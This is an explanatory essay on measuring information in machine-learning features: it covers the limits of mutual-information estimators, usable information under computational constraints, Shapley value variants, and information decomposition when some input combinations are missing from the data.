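You can't tell from a sample how many values a variable has if nearly all of them are rare. Suppose Y is a copy of X, so I(X;Y) equals H(X), and 1,000 samples contain no value twice. X might have 2²⁰⁰ equally likely values, which would make the mutual information 200 bits. But if X had only 100 million equally likely values, the mutual information would be 26.6 bits, and 1,000 samples would still contain no repeats 99.5% of the time. The samples look the same in both cases, so a procedure that rarely overstates the information can't report 200 bits in either.

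McAllester and Stratos also tested estimators on artificial data with known mutual information, using 128 samples at each training step. The table converts some of their results to bits.

| True value | CPC | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 |

CPC trains a network to pick each sample's true partner out of a batch of 128, so its estimate cannot exceed log₂ 128, or 7 bits. MINE trains a network to maximize a lower bound on the divergence between true pairs and random ones, and its estimates are unstable. The last method trains one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. It was by far the most accurate, but its estimate can be too high or too low because it is the difference between two upper bounds. On randomly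 paired news articles, which should share almost no information, it gave −2.4 bits. All these figures are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator to come as close as possible to the known answer.

Murphy and Bassett avoid the problem by never measuring a large amount at once. In their glass study, most of the 100 densities supplied a bit or less, far below the 27 bits that 1,000 samples could guarantee. They also know the exact probability p(u|x) of every code, because they chose the form of the noise. They can therefore calculate

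average log₂ [p(u|x) / mean p(u|x′)]

where x is the input that produced the code u, and the mean is over a batch of inputs x′. If the batch includes x, the result is on average a lower bound on the information in the code. If it leaves x out, the result is an upper bound. With batches of 1,024 inputs and an average over eight draws, the two bounds were about 0.01 bits apart. In a separate test with artificial codes, Murphy and Bassett could keep them within 0.1 bits of each other for codes that carried up to 6 bits.

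This works well for measuring the bits taken from each feature. Even if the uncertainties of all 100 densities added up, the total would be uncertain by only about 1 bit out of 20. The bounds do not include the error from having only about a thousand held-out examples of glass. The same solution does not work for PID, because PID needs the joint information in whole features, and compressing them first would change what it decomposes. PID measures would still disagree even if the joint information were known exactly.

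### Information that a model can use

Suppose one column of the hospital's records contains the doctor's final report on each patient, encrypted. The report states whether the patient died, and anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. The column therefore contains all the information about the outcome, but it is useless to a model that cannot break the encryption.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use a similar example to motivate a different measure. They first fix a set V of allowed predictors. Each predictor f assigns probabilities f[x] to the target after seeing x, and probabilities f[∅] when it has no input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any allowed predictor can achieve:

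H_V(Y|X) = min average −log₂ f[x](y), over f in V

H_V(Y) = min average −log₂ f[∅](y), over f in V

*Usable information* is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

V must allow predictors to ignore the input, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. The measure is not symmetric, which is why it is written with an arrow. For example, a fast program can encrypt a report but cannot recover the report from the encrypted text.

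Decrypting the column raises its usable information from almost nothing to the full amount. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it more mildly, saying that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality still holds for Shannon information.

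Information can be hard to use even when it isn't encrypted. In the four-feature example, where Y = (X1, X3 XOR X4) and X2 copies X1, suppose V contains only predictors that add up a separate contribution from each feature. The features then carry 1 usable bit, the first half of Y, because no such predictor can represent XOR. Replacing X3 with X3 XOR X4 raises the total to 2 usable bits, although the mutual information is 2 bits in both cases. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about network layers, which can encode a target so nonlinearly that little of the information is usable.

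*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the common scale of usable bits as the framework's key strength, but the scale is common only while V stays the same. Suppose a fair coin determines whether Y is close to 10 or close to −10. The coin carries at most 1 bit of mutual information. If V allows only bell curves with a variance of one half, the coin carries about 144 usable bits, because without it the best prediction is a single curve centered on zero, which makes both values of Y extremely improbable. For these predictors, usable information is the reduction in squared error, expressed in different units.

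Several methods therefore already measure usable information about the target. The loss of a bottleneck's decoder measures how well that network can predict the target from the codes, although the bits taken from each feature are still ordinary mutual information. If a distributed bottleneck received the encrypted column, its networks would learn nothing from it, and the penalty would reduce the column's allocation to zero. This suits an analyst who wants to know what a model can use, but a zero could then also mean that the information was too hard to learn.

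L2X and EVAL-X also score a selection by how well a trained predictor performs with it, although with L2X the choice of features can reveal the answer. The error version of Hi-Fi measures usable information too, so its results depend on the model. PID atoms and the scores of Wollstadt and colleagues and Westphal and colleagues are defined using mutual information, so the encrypted column would get full credit under them.

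Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that if V is not too complex and the predicted probabilities stay within fixed limits, the error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. The difference of entropies that McAllester and Stratos tested is an estimate of this kind. McAllester and Stratos's theorem does not apply to it because it is not guaranteed to stay below the mutual information.

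### When the original model uses something else

Usable information depends on the best predictor in a set, and a particular model may leave much of it unused. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained linear classifiers to read features from the activity of image networks. Some of the images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Using one layer of a network with random weights, the classifiers could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. In networks trained to recognize one feature, such as shape, the classifiers read the irrelevant features less accurately, but still better than chance. A network can therefore contain information that is easy to extract but doesn't affect its output.

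They also studied images in which two features predicted the label equally well. After training, color was much easier to read than shape when those two were paired, and shape was easier to read than texture. This order matched how easy the features were to read before training. In some cases, an easy but less reliable feature suppressed a harder and more reliable one. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a similar result for simple patterns and symbols, and suggests that networks learn whichever solution takes less training.

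A bottleneck selects features by a different criterion, the number of bits needed to encode them. If color and shape each identify one of seven equally common classes, each takes 2.8 bits, so the exact loss of a distributed bottleneck is the same whichever it uses. An ordinary network may use color while the bottlenecked one uses shape. Janssen and colleagues note that a random forest may use two copies of a feature equally often, whereas lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that removes features, may use only one.

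Measuring information about the model's own output does not show which features the model relies on, because a feature the model never receives can still carry that information. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years in a survey of 25,535 people. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The version of Shapley values that fills in unknown features according to their correlations with the known ones still gave body mass index some credit for the predictions, while the version that breaks these correlations gave it none. In the four-feature example, X2 carries a full bit about the output of a model that reads only X1.

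Experiments on the original model can detect the difference. Here are four ways a model could compute the first half of Y. All of them are correct whenever X1 and X2 agree, as they always do in the data.

| Rule | Output when X1 = 0, X2 = 1 | Output when X1 = 1, X2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Read X1 | 0 | 1 |
| Read X2 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 OR X2 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 AND X2 | 0 | 0 |

Two artificial inputs are enough to tell the four rules apart, whereas no amount of real data would be.

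Chen and colleagues tested the same idea on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by both versions of Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that breaks correlations, because the other ranks some features highly even though the model barely uses them. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the ranking that breaks correlations.

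The usual objection is that such tests use inputs the model never encountered in training. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows this with two correlated features. Many of the test points lie where there was little or no training data, so the model has to extrapolate. How much this matters depends on whether such inputs could occur in use. If X1 and X2 are two sensors and one can fail, an analyst needs to know what the model does when they disagree. If they can never disagree, the four rules are equivalent in practice, and it makes no difference which copy the model uses.

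Comparing the outputs of the two models is a weaker test. Murphy found that vision transformers with tight, loose and no bottlenecks gave similar class probabilities for most images. But the four rules also agree on all real data, so similar outputs do not imply similar use of the features. A better test is to make the same change to both models' inputs. For example, pasting copies of a patch into images, as Murphy did with two restricted models, could show whether the ordinary transformer also responds to repetition. Murphy's measure of similarity between attention heads requires noisy codes, so it cannot compare the two models unless an analyst adds noise to the ordinary transformer's heads after training.

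The hospital could also replace its model with the bottlenecked one. The allocation would then describe the model in use, though the bottleneck may make that model less accurate.

### From the model to the world

A feature can be informative about an outcome without affecting it. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and tells Ben the result, and Ben repeats what he heard to Carol, who writes it down. If Ben and Carol each hear correctly nine times in ten, Ann's result and Carol's note share 0.32 bits of information. Now suppose Ben tosses the coin and tells Ann and Carol separately, and each hears correctly nine times in ten. Every combination of answers has the same probability as before, but changing Ann's answer would affect Carol's note only in the first case.

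Without further assumptions, any method that uses only these probabilities must give the same result in both cases. Janssen and colleagues use this pair of causal structures to explain why their score credits features that merely share a cause with the target.

Information can still help researchers decide which experiments to run. Chen and colleagues used real gene activity measurements from leukemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a lasso model and ranked the genes by both versions of Shapley values. The version that spreads credit among correlated genes found more of the 40. Crediting genes that the model does not use is helpful here because the model may have selected the wrong gene from a correlated group.

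Data may also leave out some combinations of inputs. Bohm, Ragusa and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information Decomposition*, describe two devices with two switches each. One computes OR and the other XOR, but the investigator never sees either device with both switches on.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | OR device | XOR device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
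| 1 | 1 | 1 (never seen) | 0 (never seen) |

The XOR and OR devices produced identical sets of observations, so no analysis of those observations can show which device they came from. But each switch is informative alone in the OR device, and neither is in the XOR device.

Bohm and colleagues therefore decompose the complete table of inputs and outputs instead of the observed data. They give every combination of inputs equal weight, which makes the inputs independent. They count the information each input carries alone as its independent contribution and the rest of the total as synergy, as in the older measure that Griffith and Koch criticized. This synergy cannot be negative when the inputs are independent. The OR device has 0.31 bits of independent information for each switch and 0.19 bits of synergy. The XOR device has 1 bit of synergy and no independent information.

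When some combinations are missing, the method fills them in with many possible outputs, including random ones, and decomposes each completed table. For the two devices, synergy ranges from 0.19 to 1 bit and each switch's independent information from 0 to 0.31 bits. If the missing output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the synergy is 0.61 bits. Each completed table is a different system that fits the data, so, as Bohm and colleagues emphasize, the range is not an error margin around one true value.

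The analyst first has to decide whether a missing combination of inputs is impossible or just unobserved, and cannot tell from the data. Bohm and colleagues give the example of an animal shelter that records dog, cat, other and sex as four yes-or-no inputs. Only 6 of the 16 combinations can occur, so the analyst should merge the first three inputs into one with three values. In the four-feature example, if X1 and X2 can never differ, they should likewise be merged into one feature. That feature has 1 bit of independent information, and X3 and X4 have 1 bit of synergy. If X1 and X2 could differ but never do in the data, the answer depends on what Y would be when they differ. Under the four rules in the earlier table, X2's independent information about the first half of Y is 0, 1, 0.31 and 0.31 bits.

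The method gives one answer for a complete table partly because it leaves out redundancy. Bohm and colleagues say they change what is being decomposed and do not resolve the debate over PID. The method also weights all combinations equally, even those that almost never occur, so its results describe the device rather than its typical use.

Bohm and colleagues' most realistic example concerns seven genes that together predict whether cancer cells resist a drug. Each gene is either on or off, which gives 128 patterns, and the data from 536 cell lines include all but four. They analyzed about 400,000 ways of filling in those four. The resulting ranges probably understate the uncertainty, because the other 124 patterns average only about four cell lines each. With 20 such genes there would be over a million patterns, and nearly all of them would be missing from data on 536 cell lines.

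Completing the table also does not reveal causes. In the example of Ann, Ben and Carol, both of Ann's answers occur in the data, so nothing is missing, but the method gives 0.32 bits whether or not her answer affects Carol's note. Setting the inputs at random solves both problems, because every combination can then occur and no hidden cause can link the inputs to the outcome. This is easy with two switches or a trained model, but rarely possible with a patient's age or weight.
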